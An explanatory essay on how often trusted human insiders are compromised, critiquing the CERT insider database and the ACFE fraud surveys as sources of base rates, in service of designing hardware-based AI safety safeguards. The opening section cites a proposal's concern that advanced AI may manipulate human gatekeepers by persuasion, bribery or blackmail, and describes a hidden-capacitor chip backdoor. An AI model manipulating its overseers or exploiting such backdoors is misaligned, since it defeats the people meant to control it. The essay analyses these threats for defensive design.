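# How often trusted insiders are compromised: base rates and the underreporting problem

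## What a compromise rate is and why recorded cases do not give it

Insider compromise is a deliberate breach of trust by someone to whom an organisation has given access, such as a clerk who embezzles or an intelligence officer who sells secrets. Auditors and security researchers have gathered many such cases, mainly to learn how offenders operate and how employers catch them. The designer of a safeguard wants to use the same cases to find a base rate, which is how often people in comparable positions commit such a breach in a given length of time.

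Suppose a safeguard depends on six people who hold keys, inspect equipment or approve exceptions. How likely is it that one of them will take a bribe, give in to a threat or turn against the employer within the next year?

Proposals to enforce AI safety rules in hardware raise this question, even when they are meant to take people out of the process. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that dangerous equipment, such as chips that run AI models or machines that synthesise DNA, should act only after secure hardware has checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys a formal rule. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this partly because they expect advanced AI to manipulate human gatekeepers through "persuasion, bribery or blackmail". But a proof-checking chip is only as trustworthy as its manufacture. The paper describes an attack in which a rare instruction charges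 a capacitor hidden in a chip until a backdoor opens, and it therefore calls for protected manufacturing and for hardware that inspectors can check for such flaws. The safeguard still depends on people as long as they make, install and inspect the chips.

Later designs have the same dependence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for chips that run only with authorisation, outsiders' trust depends on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the loading of secret keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which describes signed hardware licences for AI systems, treats custody of the signing key as a "first-class trust assumption", because whoever holds the key has the authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) requires devices that withstand tampering by states, but a state able to attack a chip can also approach the people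 who look after it.

### The terms

An insider is a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses similar wording. A guardian is an insider whose honest conduct a technical safeguard depends on. At a chip factory, the technician who loads the keys is a guardian, while an accountant is an insider but not a guardian.

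A compromise is a deliberate breach of trust by an insider, whether for money, under coercion, or out of conviction or grievance. CISA's term "insider threat" is broader and includes mistakes such as losing a storage device or mistyping an email address. CISA updated its guide in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that insider threats may still involve negligence or unintentional acts. Anyone calculating a compromise rate from a count of "insider incidents" therefore has to remove the mistakes first.

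The unit of exposure is the person-year, which is one person holding a position for one year. Two inspectors who serve six months each make one person-year. The denominator of a rate is the number of person-years in which a compromise could have occurred. Epidemiologists measure disease the same way. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes ten people whom researchers follow for between four and twelve months each. Three of them fall ill over a total of 87 person-months, so the rate is 3 cases per 87 person-months, or about 0.41 per person-year. The method works well when staff come and go, but a hundred people in their first month contribute the same total as one person over a hundred months, even though new recruits and veterans may not be equally likely to be compromised.

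The underlying rate is the number of compromises that begin per person-year, while the recorded rate is the number that enter a dataset per person-year.

A compromise rate is measured per year because people change after they pass vetting, so each further year in post is another year in which a compromise can begin. The political scientist Scott Sagan compares background checks to snapshots in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*. Multiplying the rate by the time in post gives approximately the probability that someone is compromised during that time. According to Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, this approximation noticeably overstates the probability once the risk exceeds about 20%. At 20 compromises per 10,000 person-years, a trusted insider has a 0.2% chance of being compromised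 in one year and about a 2% chance over ten years.

Small rates also add up across a workforce. The FBI had about 27,000 employees in 2003, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years, a workforce that size would have two or three new compromises a year on average. Sagan makes this point when he calls such betrayals improbable on any given day but highly probable over time.

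### Rate and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of people who are compromised at a given moment. It depends on how often compromises begin and on how long they last:

prevalence ≈ underlying rate × average duration

Rothman says this approximation requires a stable rate and average duration, and a prevalence below about 0.1. (The exact formula divides the product of rate and duration by one plus that product.) At a rate of 20 compromises per 10,000 person-years and an average duration of three years, 60 people in 10,000, or 0.6%, are compromised at any moment. If each compromise is a theft that is over within a day, the same rate gives a prevalence of about 5 in a million.

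The case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, shows how far the rate of compromise and its prevalence can differ. He spied intermittently from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). If the bureau had kept its 2003 headcount of about 27,000 throughout, those 21 years would amount to roughly 570,000 person-years. His case alone would then add one compromise per 570,000 person-years to the rate, but one person in 27,000 to the prevalence on every day of that period.

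Which figure a designer needs depends on the guardian's task. For an inspector who signs off a single shipment, it is the prevalence on that day. For someone who keeps a key for five years, it is the prevalence at the start plus the chance that a compromise begins during the term. How long a compromise lasts is hard to learn, because investigators can date the start and end only of the cases they solve, and unsolved cases may well last longer. Hanssen was arrested two months before his mandatory retirement date.

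### Where cases drop out

A case has to go through several steps before it appears in a dataset, and it can drop out at any of them. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, and investigators have to trace it to a person. The employer then has to record it as a deliberate breach, and someone has to disclose that record outside the organisation. Finally, whoever compiles the dataset has to find the case and judge that it meets the inclusion criteria.

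Hanssen gave away the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. He spied on and off for two decades before investigators traced the betrayals to him. People can also misread a plain warning. Sagan describes an FBI agent who learned that an army major was emailing a jihadi cleric about whether it was permissible to kill fellow soldiers, and decided the major was doing research. The major later shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood. In his work on insiders, Sagan was most surprised by how inventively colleagues explain away such evidence.

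In August 2014 the turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, lost its lubricating oil and the reactor shut down automatically. Regulators soon thought that a worker had probably caused the loss deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The reactor stayed offline for more than five months, and the repairs cost over €100 million. More than five years later the police were still asking the public to help identify the suspect, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. Although everyone concerned knew about the case, a dataset of identified offenders would have had no entry for it at that date.

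The later points depend more on incentives than on detective work. An employer may accept a resignation and write nothing down, or keep a full internal file and tell no one. Someone who compiles cases from court records will miss a thief whose employer fired them without pressing charges.

Two probabilities can summarize the sequence. The detection probability is the chance that someone ever notices a compromise and traces it to a person. The reporting probability is the chance that a detected compromise is disclosed and enters a given dataset. The reporting probability differs between datasets, even for the same workforce.

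### One count, two rates

With these two probabilities, the number of cases to expect in a dataset is:

recorded cases = people × years × underlying rate × detection probability × reporting probability

Take two organisations, each with 1,000 guardians over ten years, which makes 10,000 person-years. In organisation A the underlying rate is 20 per 10,000 person-years, the detection probability is 0.4 and the reporting probability is 0.5. In organisation B the rate is 5 per 10,000, detection is 0.8 and every detected case enters the dataset. The cases might drop out like this:

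| Stage | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| A compromise begins | 20 | 5 |
| Someone notices | 10 | 4 |
| Investigators trace it to a person | 8 | 4 |
| The employer records it | 6 | 4 |
| Someone discloses it | 5 | 4 |
| It enters the dataset | 4 | 4 |

Both organisations end up with four recorded cases, so nobody can tell from the records alone which has the higher rate. If the designer's six guardians act independently, the chance that at least one turns within a year is about 1.2% at A's rate and 0.3% at B's. Over ten years, the chances are about 11% and 3%.

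Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes it for crimes that students report to their colleges. The model assumes that the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and that each event enters the records with a fixed probability. The recorded count then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the true rate times the reporting probability. Any two combinations of rate and reporting probability with the same product fit the data equally well. Bradshaw and Blei credit Moreno and Girón (1998) with stating the problem for this model.

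Chance adds a separate uncertainty. If the formula gives an expected four cases, the actual count will fall between one and eight about 96% of the time. More data reduces this uncertainty but does not solve the main problem. With a hundred times as many person-years, both organisations would record about 400 cases, and the analyst would know the recorded rate precisely but would know no more about the underlying rate.

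If every recorded case is genuine, the records show that at least four compromises occurred in each organisation. They set no upper limit, because 400 compromises would also leave four entries if only one in a hundred came to light. An analyst cannot solve this by choosing priors meant to express ignorance about the unknowns. Moreno and Girón gave the reporting probability a uniform prior, which treats every value from zero to one as equally plausible, and combined it with a standard uninformative prior for the rate. The expected true number of events was infinite, because very low reporting probabilities kept too much weight and each implies an enormous hidden total.

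Estimating how many cases go unrecorded requires information from outside the records. Some researchers have a sample in which they know the count is complete. Bradshaw and Blei had no such sample, so they used a national crime survey that asks people about offences whether or not they told the police. The survey helped them interpret a rise of almost half in reported assaults across nearly 2,000 US colleges between 2014 and 2018, when student numbers barely changed. The rise could have meant more assaults or more willingness to report them. Their model suggests that reporting rates did increase.

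A rise in recorded insider cases may likewise mean that more insiders are being compromised or that more cases are being detected. Surveys of victims are less help here, because an organisation that does not know it has a spy cannot report him. Estimates of detection have to come from other sources, such as tests in which the employer plants a temptation.

Explanatory variables alone do not separate the true rate from under-reporting either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) states that its model cannot determine automatically whether a variable relates to the true rate or to the under-reporting. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) reviews the same ambiguity in a related model, in which two different sets of parameters give identical predictions. If staff with access to large payments account for more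 recorded frauds per head, they may steal more often, or auditors may watch them more closely.

### Three faults that need different remedies

Critics of insider statistics often use "underreporting" to mean one of three problems. One is a missing denominator. The CERT insider incident database, a collection of proven cases, lists offenders but not the employees in similar jobs who could have offended and did not. Oregon State University gives the example of influenza, where 1,000 cases in a small New Hampshire town and 100,000 in New York City cannot be compared without the two populations. Even if every offender were detected, calculating a rate would still require a count of all the employees who could have offended.

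Undetected cases make the numerator too small, and an accurate headcount does not correct this. A tally of FBI spies that ended in December 1999 would have omitted Hanssen, who was not arrested until 2001, even if the bureau knew exactly how many people it employed. Correcting the numerator requires an estimate of the detection probability.

Selection bias is distortion that occurs when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those outside it. The ACFE reports draw on cases that fraud examiners investigated, so they omit frauds that employers settled without an examiner, and those are probably not a random sample of all fraud. Selection bias can distort the apparent mix of cases even when the estimated total is right. Suppose there are 100 compromises for money, of which 60 are recorded, and 100 under coercion, of which 10 are recorded. An analyst who knew that the records hold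 35% of all cases would correctly scale the 70 entries up to 200. But the analyst would still conclude that 86% of compromised insiders act for money, when the true share is half, and might advise a designer to spend on salaries and financial checks while leaving the guardians' families unprotected against threats.

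## Collections of proven cases: the CERT insider incident database

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense, has collected insider cases since 2001. SEI uses them in its Common Sense Guides, which advise employers on preventing insider attacks. The guides give percentages of cases by sector, type of crime and events in the insider's life, and readers can easily mistake these for base rates.

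### How the file grew

The collection began as a joint project with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. Researchers searched news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's computer-fraud investigations for attacks between 1996 and 2002 on critical infrastructure, such as banking, energy and telecommunications. For each case, they read investigative reports and court records, then answered several hundred questions about the insider, the employer and the technical steps of the attack. For their report on 49 sabotage incidents, they also interviewed one of the insiders and people at 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecuting agencies.

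The Secret Service supplied 150 case files in all, and the first Common Sense Guide (2005) rested on them. The file then grew as follows:

| Year | Cases in the file |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 150 |
| 2009 | about 250 |
| 2012 | more than 700 |
| 2018 | more than 1,500 |
| 2021 | more than 3,000 |

The 2009 figure comes from *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009), and the 2012 figure comes from "Insider Threat Database Structure" in *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*. The last two figures come from *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (Software Engineering Institute, 2018) and the seventh edition, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021).

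The collection grew twentyfold in 16 years because of the money and labour that went into finding cases, so its growth does not show that insider crime rose. CyLab, a security institute at Carnegie Mellon, paid for the search to continue after the Secret Service study, and Cappelli and colleagues thank an SEI librarian who gave up many weekends to find source material for more than 100 new cases. By 2018 interns were reviewing cases, and SEI had widened the scope to include workplace violence and begun to gather incidents from outside the United States.

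The first 150 cases occurred over seven years, or about 21 a year. The next 100 or so occurred between 2003 and 2007, or about 20 a year. Between the 2018 and 2021 guides, the file gained some 1,500 cases, or about 500 a year. Many of those crimes may have happened long before anyone entered them, so the jump is weak evidence of when insiders offended. Surveys do not show a matching surge in insiders' share of electronic crime. In a 2007 survey cited by Cappelli and colleagues, insiders had committed 31% of the electronic crimes for which respondents could identify the perpetrator. In a 2017 survey cited in the Software Engineering Institute's sixth edition, respondents knew or suspected that insiders had caused 20% of electronic crimes. Gardner and colleagues write that research, including their own, consistently reveals a growing problem, which may be true, but the size of the file is not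 evidence for it.

### What the entry rule removes

The seventh edition describes the database as a collection of publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable in a civil action. The statistics in the Software Engineering Institute's 2019 slides, *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement*, cover domestic incidents that have public information and did not end in a dismissal or an out-of-court settlement. Most of these cases went through federal criminal courts.

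This strict rule has an advantage over how people first collected these cases. In the early 1970s Donn Parker began a file of computer-abuse cases at the Stanford Research Institute, drawing much of it from press reports. In a 1980 survey of computer-crime studies, John Taber objected that researchers were treating unverified newspaper stories as data. Requiring a court judgment largely avoids that problem, since few of CERT's offenders are likely to be innocent, but it also leaves out a great many guilty insiders.

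One case in the 2005 sabotage study would not qualify under the present rule. A city employee lost a promotion to finance director and deleted files from his own and a colleague's computers the day before the new director started. Investigators identified him, but nobody filed criminal charges, and the city let him resign. According to Keeney and colleagues, common reasons such cases never reach court are that the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, the evidence is too thin, or the employer fears bad publicity. All three could easily apply to a bribed inspector, because the bribe may leave no visible damage, only two people may know about it, and the employer's reputation may depend on its inspections.

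The database also excludes cases without a known culprit, so it would have excluded the sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor. The 2005 study includes a laid-off software developer who broke into his former employer's network, defaced its website and emailed customers their own passwords. The first investigation failed to identify him. Six weeks later he attacked again, resetting every network password and altering 4,000 pricing records, and he was eventually caught and sent to prison. If he had stopped after the first attack, the study might never have included him.

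The third and sixth editions leave out espionage involving classified national security information, but The CERT Guide to Insider Threats lists national security espionage among the crimes in the database. A spy convicted in open court can therefore be in the database without affecting the percentages in those two editions. Spies are missing from both if their agency removes them quietly to avoid revealing secrets at a trial, or if they flee or die before a verdict.

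A detected compromise enters CERT's file only if five things happen: the employer calls in the authorities or sues, prosecutors or the employer pursue the case, it ends in a judgment rather than a settlement, the record is public, and a researcher finds it. The reporting probability is the product of the chances of each step. If each chance were even, about 3% of detected compromises would enter the file. Nobody has measured these chances for CERT's cases, so the 3% only illustrates how quickly moderate losses compound.

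In 2018 the database also held more than 150 unintentional incidents, such as lost laptops and misdirected emails, that did not meet the rule. According to the Software Engineering Institute's sixth edition, no court had ruled on any of them. The sixth edition excluded these incidents from its analysis of malicious attacks, which used 1,154 of the more than 1,500 cases.

### What the percentages are percentages of

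The seventh edition's headline figures each rest on a different number of incidents:

| Breakdown | Incidents behind it | What the guide reports |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 1,314 | Theft of intellectual property, fraud and sabotage, with some overlap |
| Financial loss | 1,179 | Four bands, from under $10,000 to $1 million or more |
| Victim's sector | 1,515 | Finance and insurance 28%, public administration 20%, healthcare and social assistance 9.5%, manufacturing 9% |
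| Stressors | Not given | Termination 375, resignation 245, change of position 55, merger or acquisition 43, emerging financial problems 33 |

Even the largest of these bases covers only about half of the 3,000 cases. For stressors, the guide gives counts without the number of cases checked. Termination appeared in about 12% of cases if researchers looked for stressors in all 3,000, but in 29% if they looked only in the 1,314 cases they classified by type.

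A sector share becomes more informative when it is set against the size of the sector:

relative rate = share of cases ÷ share of workforce

Finance and insurance had roughly 6.5 million of about 145 million US payroll jobs around 2020, or 4.5%, but accounts for 28% of the cases, about six times its share of jobs. Healthcare and social assistance had around 20 million jobs, or 14%, and accounts for 9.5% of the cases, about 0.7 times its share of jobs. Per worker, finance therefore appears in the database about nine times as often as healthcare. Public administration accounts for 20% of the cases, but dividing that by the share of all government employees would make its relative rate too low, because those employees include teachers and hospital staff, and the guide lists education and healthcare separately.

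The database records nine times as many crimes per bank employee as per hospital employee, but several features of the collection favour finance. The first Secret Service study was about banking, and the Secret Service files that CERT built on were computer-fraud investigations. Embezzling from a federally insured bank is a federal crime, and federal courts supplied most of the cases in the 2019 slides. Banks also count their money every day, so they may notice a theft that a hospital would miss. If a crime by a bank employee were nine times as likely to enter the database as one by a hospital employee, the underlying rates would be equal. The ratio also counts all workers, whether or not they have access to anything worth stealing, and divides cases from about 25 years by one year's employment.

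An absolute rate calculated this way is far too low to guide the design of a safeguard. US payrolls averaged roughly 135 million jobs between 1996 and 2021, or about 3.5 billion person-years in total, so three thousand cases amount to slightly less than one per million person-years. Robert Hanssen's case alone gives the FBI a rate about twice as high. The national figure is still a reasonable lower limit, apart from the few foreign and unintentional cases it includes.

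Person-years of employment may not be the right measure of exposure, because insiders can attack after they leave. In the 2005 sabotage study, 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors when they attacked, and fewer than half of all the insiders still had authorised access. Many got in through back doors, shared accounts or other people's passwords. If a guardian's key still works after they resign, the years after the resignation also belong in the denominator.

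### Offenders without a comparison group

Termination is first on the guide's list of stressors, but the database cannot establish that dismissed employees are dangerous. An employer needs to know how many people who lose their jobs go on to offend, and the database can show only how many offenders had lost their jobs.

To get from one to the other, a researcher needs the same information about people who did not offend. When offending is rare, the calculation is:

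relative rate ≈ (offenders with the trait ÷ offenders without it) ÷ (comparable staff with the trait ÷ comparable staff without it)

If 30% of offenders had been through a dismissal, compared with 3% of comparable staff, dismissed people would offend at about 14 times the rate of others. If the share among comparable staff were also 30%, the two rates would be the same. If it were 50%, dismissed people would offend at less than half the rate of others. CERT's data cover only offenders, so they are consistent with all three conclusions. Epidemiologists fill this gap with a case-control study, in which they select people without the disease from the population that produced the patients and ask both groups the same questions. Researchers could do this with insiders by drawing colleagues at random from the same employers, but they would learn only how much a trait raises or lowers the rate of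 offending, not the rate itself.

Some of the recorded traits are also hard to separate from the crime. The most common "concerning behavior" in the seventh edition, with 89 incidents, is going to work for a competitor. The third edition had a class of crime for insiders who stole information for business advantage, such as to get a new job or start a company. People who commit that crime usually change jobs, so the job change is partly built into the definition and is poor evidence of why they did it.

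Hindsight and the depth of the sources both affect what researchers record. Keeney and colleagues traced each incident back from the harm to the moment when the insider first had the idea, and found that a negative event at work had triggered most of the sabotage. Nobody traced the colleagues who had an equally bad year and did nothing. In the Software Engineering Institute's 2019 slides, only 51 of about 1,100 insiders showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those had committed sabotage. Fraudsters may well be more contented than saboteurs, but people who write court files on fraud also have little reason to mention the defendant's mood. An analyst who assumes that a defendant was contented because the file doesn't mention mood will undercount the disgruntled.

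SEI has also tried to study the influence of the workplace in other ways. Three raters scored three incidents for how well the employer seemed to support the insider, and found low support in each, though Gardner and colleagues themselves say that no general conclusion follows from these incidents. SEI then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider risk programmes. The 23 responses showed less computer misbehaviour where employees felt more support from their organisation. Unlike a file of offenders, the survey can be used to compare better and worse workplaces. But it is very small, and it covered the frequency of misbehaviour in general, most of which is presumably far less serious than selling a key.

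### How attacks unfold

CERT does not present its database as a random sample. Keeney and colleagues warned in 2005 that their cases might not represent those missing from press, court and Secret Service records, and that this limited how far anyone could generalise. Gardner and colleagues argue that surveys, artificial data and anonymised company records all have problems with sensitivity or validity, and that collecting incidents is "one of the most reliable and accessible means of collecting dependable data". They want the data to study how insider incidents unfold.

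At a defence manufacturer, a system administrator who resented his shrinking role moved the company's critical software onto a single server. He then intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusive behaviour, a program he had planted deleted the last copy of the software. The damage exceeded $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs. An engineer can learn from this case that nobody should control both a system and its backup, and that lesson holds however often such attacks happen.

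Selection still matters here because the database covers only attackers who were caught. Best Practice 22 in the seventh edition states that information about past incidents covers only those that someone detected and could investigate effectively. The 2005 study found that insiders mostly used unsophisticated methods to exploit weaknesses, and that victims usually noticed only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. More careful insiders may have used better methods and left no such signs. These cases may therefore be a poor guide to insiders such as a guardian who quietly approves a tampered chip.

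The sixth edition also claims more than its evidence supports when it says that its practices would have prevented or detected the attacks in the database if the victims had followed them. Testing that claim would require finding out how many organisations that did follow the practices were attacked anyway.

### A standard for recording incidents

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has since designed a common format for insider cases, the Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard (IIDES). SEI's *IIDES Repository* (2024) sets out the format, and SEI's podcast *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* (2025) introduced it to a wider audience. According to SEI's *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, practitioners can use it to build up their own case files, remove identifying details and share the results.

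The fields could correct some of the older file's faults. The Software Engineering Institute's *PYIIDES package*, which documents a software version of the standard, describes records that can include when the employer first became aware of the incident, who detected it and how, and the date of each action by the insider. Together these dates would show how long detected compromises last, which is one of the quantities needed to calculate prevalence. Other fields cover the legal response, including the dates on which a plaintiff dropped the case or the parties settled, so an employer can record cases that CERT's court rule would exclude.

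The standard has no field for the number of employees. The closest entry is a yes-or-no field for whether the victim is a privately owned business with 500 or fewer employees, which puts a dental practice and a 450-person chip designer in the same category. The standard also has no field for how many people held the same access as the offender. A record includes the offender's hiring date and time in the job, but no equivalent data on colleagues who did not offend.

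IIDES classifies jobs and industries by the US government's standard systems, so an analyst who wanted to add denominators could match its cases to official employment statistics much more finely than the seventh edition's sector shares allow. This would still be too coarse for guardians, since no government statistic covers the people who hold signing keys. Employers would have to report how many people held each sensitive role every year, including years without an incident. Otherwise, because IIDES creates a record only when something goes wrong, the data would omit organisations that had no incidents, and any rate calculated from it would be too high.

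Employers also won't necessarily share cases just because a format exists. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, asks organisations to send it their closed insider cases directly. Some have sent five, others fifty or several hundred. These can include cases that never went to court, but a contributor with hundreds of cases may have more offenders, more staff or a better investigations team.

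### The synthetic dataset

The incident file is separate from the "CERT insider threat dataset", which machine-learning researchers use to train and test software that looks for suspicious behaviour. CERT produced the dataset with the company ExactData, with sponsorship from the US defence research agency DARPA. According to SEI's description, which OODA Loop reproduces, both the background data and the malicious actors are synthetic.

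The simulated dataset is easily confused with the incident file because they share a name. The makers of the simulation decided how many of its employees would be malicious, so dividing the offenders by the users gives a precise figure, but only for the ratio they chose. Packt's *insider threat detection*, part of a book on machine learning, describes the simulation as a combination of real case studies and actual "neutral clients" from a defence corporation. A reader could conclude from this that the dataset follows a real workforce in which a known number of people turned malicious, and so provides the headcount that the incident file lacks.

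## Surveys of fraud examiners: the ACFE reports

CERT's file leaves out insiders whose employers dealt with them privately. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body with more than 95,000 members, learns of many of those cases by surveying the people who investigated them. It published its first survey in 1996 and has released a new edition every two years since 2002.

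The ACFE studies "occupational fraud", which it defines as using one's job for personal enrichment through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources or assets. This definition excludes some compromised insiders, such as an inspector who passes tampered equipment under threat or out of conviction and gains nothing. It also includes people who pad expense claims, most of whom would presumably never sell a signing key.

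### How ACFE collects its cases

The survey behind ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) ran online from July to September 2025 and was open to certified fraud examiners. Each respondent described the single largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, then answered questions about the offender, the victim organisation and the method. A case had to meet four conditions:

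- The offender defrauded the organisation they worked for.
- The investigation took place within those 21 months.
- The investigation had finished.
- The respondent was reasonably sure who did it.

ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, or 23%.

The survey does not require a conviction or even a charge, so it includes offenders whom CERT's court rule excludes. But ACFE relies on the examiner's word. It does not ask for the names of offenders or victims, so it cannot easily check an account against a court file or tell whether two examiners described the same fraud.

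The respondents are also a small, self-selected part of the profession. For *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), ACFE invited 53,118 examiners and received 1,921 usable cases, about one for every 28 invitations. Examiners with a dramatic case may be more likely to respond. ACFE acknowledges in its *Report to the Nations* (2018) that the regional counts reflect where its members are, and it warns against reading them as a sign of where fraud is more likely. In the 2026 edition, ACFE gives a similar warning about industries. Banking and financial services supplied 439 cases, more than any other industry, but that may be because banks employ more fraud examiners.

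### What "single largest" does

Each examiner can report only their biggest case, so if one investigated thirty frauds, the study omits 29 of them. ACFE asked respondents how many fraud cases they had investigated in the past two years. Even using the lowest number in each band of answers, the average is about nine, so the 2,402 respondents would have handled at least 22,000 cases. The study includes at most roughly one in nine of those, though some of the rest may have been frauds by outsiders or unfinished investigations.

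A short calculation shows how much this can inflate the losses. Suppose that fraud losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that sigma, the standard deviation of those logarithms, is 2. Suppose also that an examiner's ten cases are independent draws from this distribution. The largest loss is below some amount x only if all ten losses are. The typical (median) largest loss is therefore the x for which:

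(share of all losses below x)^10 = 0.5

That share is 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. On a bell curve, 93.3% of values lie below a point 1.50 standard deviations above the middle, so:

typical largest loss ÷ median loss = e^(2 × 1.50) ≈ 20

The multiple grows with the caseload. The table applies the same calculation to each band in the 2026 survey:

| Cases in the past two years | Share of respondents | Typical largest loss as a multiple of the median loss |
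|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 41% | 1 to 10 |
| 6–10 | 17% | 12 to 20 |
| 11–15 | 7% | 22 to 30 |
| 16–20 | 6% | 31 to 38 |
| More than 20 | 29% | 40 or more |

The result depends heavily on sigma. For ten cases, the multiple is about 9 if sigma is 1.5 and about 42 if it is 2.5. The quartiles of the reported losses, $22,000 and $600,000, would imply a sigma of about 2.5, but that spread also reflects differences between employers and between caseloads. The spread within one examiner's caseload is unknown because the smaller cases are missing. The cases also may not be independent draws. An examiner at a supermarket chain probably sees many similar thefts, and the largest may be only a few times the usual size.

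The ACFE treats its median loss, $104,000 in 2026, as a proxy for the cost of a "typical" fraud. If every respondent had handled ten cases and sigma were 2, the median across all their cases would be only about $5,000.

The rule also tends to leave out the cases that matter most to someone designing a safeguard. A technician who takes $3,000 to approve a tampered chip may cost the employer almost no money, so hardly any examiner would report that case as their largest, however much damage the chip did later.

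### The 5% estimate

ACFE's claim that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year is based on respondents' opinions, not on the cases. In the 2018 edition, ACFE explains that it asked respondents what percentage they believed a typical organisation loses, and took the median answer. For 2026, ACFE multiplied 5% by the 2024 gross world product of $110.98 trillion to get global losses of more than $5.5 trillion.

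ACFE has repeatedly qualified the 5% figure used in that calculation. In its 2018 discussion of "imperfect data", it concedes that nobody knows how many frauds go undetected or unreported, and that the full loss may never emerge even when a fraud does. ACFE calls the 5% a general estimate based on opinion, but adds that the opinions come from more than 2,000 experts who have investigated hundreds of thousands of cases. The *2008 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud & Abuse* was blunter, stating that the estimate rested "solely on the opinions" of examiners and that readers should not take it literally. The 2026 edition says less about the method, but ACFE still warns that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

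Fraud examiners may well err in the same direction, in which case pooling their opinions would not cancel out their errors. Employers usually call them in after something has gone wrong, and none of them has seen the frauds that nobody detected.

The answers have also changed in ways that real losses probably did not. The figure was 6% in 2002, when the Journal of Accountancy cautioned that any such estimate is subjective, and ACFE reported 6% again in 2004. It fell to 5% in ACFE (2006) and rose to 7% in 2008. These estimates all concerned US organisations, so taken literally, they imply that losses rose by 40% relative to revenue between 2006 and 2008. By 2010 the survey was global and the figure was back at 5%, according to The Global Treasurer's *Organisations Lose 5% of Revenues to Fraud, Estimates ACFE* (2010). It was 5% again in 2018, 2024 and 2026. The projected worldwide loss grew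 from nearly $4 trillion in 2018 to more than $5.5 trillion in 2026 only because gross world product rose.

The multiplication is also flawed because gross world product counts the value that each business adds, while revenue counts the full price of goods each time one business sells them to another. Total revenue is therefore much larger than gross world product, so a percentage of revenue can't be applied directly to gross world product.

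A narrower survey in 2025 asked people at or familiar with US public companies about fraud losses those companies knew of. The median was 1.07% of revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *How the Fraud Risk Landscape Is Evolving*. Respondents estimated the full loss, including undetected fraud, at 2.5% of revenue, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Fraud costs public companies an estimated 2.5% of revenue* (2025). ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at US Public Companies* (2025) gives reasons to expect a gap between known and total losses, including that some frauds under way in those years had probably not yet come to light. Public companies may have tighter controls than other organisations, which could explain why the 2.5% estimate is half the usual 5%.

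Fraud can be measured where investigators can inspect a sample. *Measuring the cost of fraud* analyses 132 exercises from nine countries in which investigators drew a statistically valid sample and checked every item for signs of fraud or error. These exercises give a rate with a known denominator, but the rate is per item examined, so it does not show how many employees are dishonest.

Even if the 5% of revenue estimate were accurate, it would not give a compromise rate. A company with 50 employees and $10 million in annual revenue would lose $500,000 a year. One employee could have stolen all of it, making 2% of the staff dishonest, or all 50 could have stolen $10,000 each, making 100% dishonest.

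### Duration and detection among the frauds that came to light

The median fraud in the 2026 edition lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. The mean duration matters more than the median for calculating prevalence, and it is higher because of the few very long frauds. The mean is about 18 months, assuming that frauds in each of ACFE's duration bands averaged the band's midpoint and that the longest 5% averaged seven years. At a rate of 20 compromises per 10,000 person-years, the mean gives a prevalence of 0.3%, while the median gives 0.2%.

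Both figures cover only detected frauds. They omit frauds that were still running when the survey closed, and long-running frauds are the most likely to be left out this way. They also omit frauds then under investigation, and complicated ones probably take longer to investigate. These omissions make the typical time before detection look too short.

Undetected frauds push in the same direction. Suppose 100 frauds begin, employers detect 60 of them with the durations in the 2026 edition, and the other 40 stay hidden longer than any of those 60. The median time to detection for all 100 would be between two and three years. But an undetected theft may be over in an afternoon. Although its time to detection is unlimited, the theft was short, so leaving out such cases makes the average length of the wrongdoing look too long.

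The "single largest" rule also biases the 12-month figure upward. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that ran for more than five years, so an examiner who picks the largest case will tend to pick a long one. Because these biases push in opposite directions, 12 months is a reasonable starting point for large detected frauds but a poor guide to how long a careful spy or a bribed inspector would go undetected.

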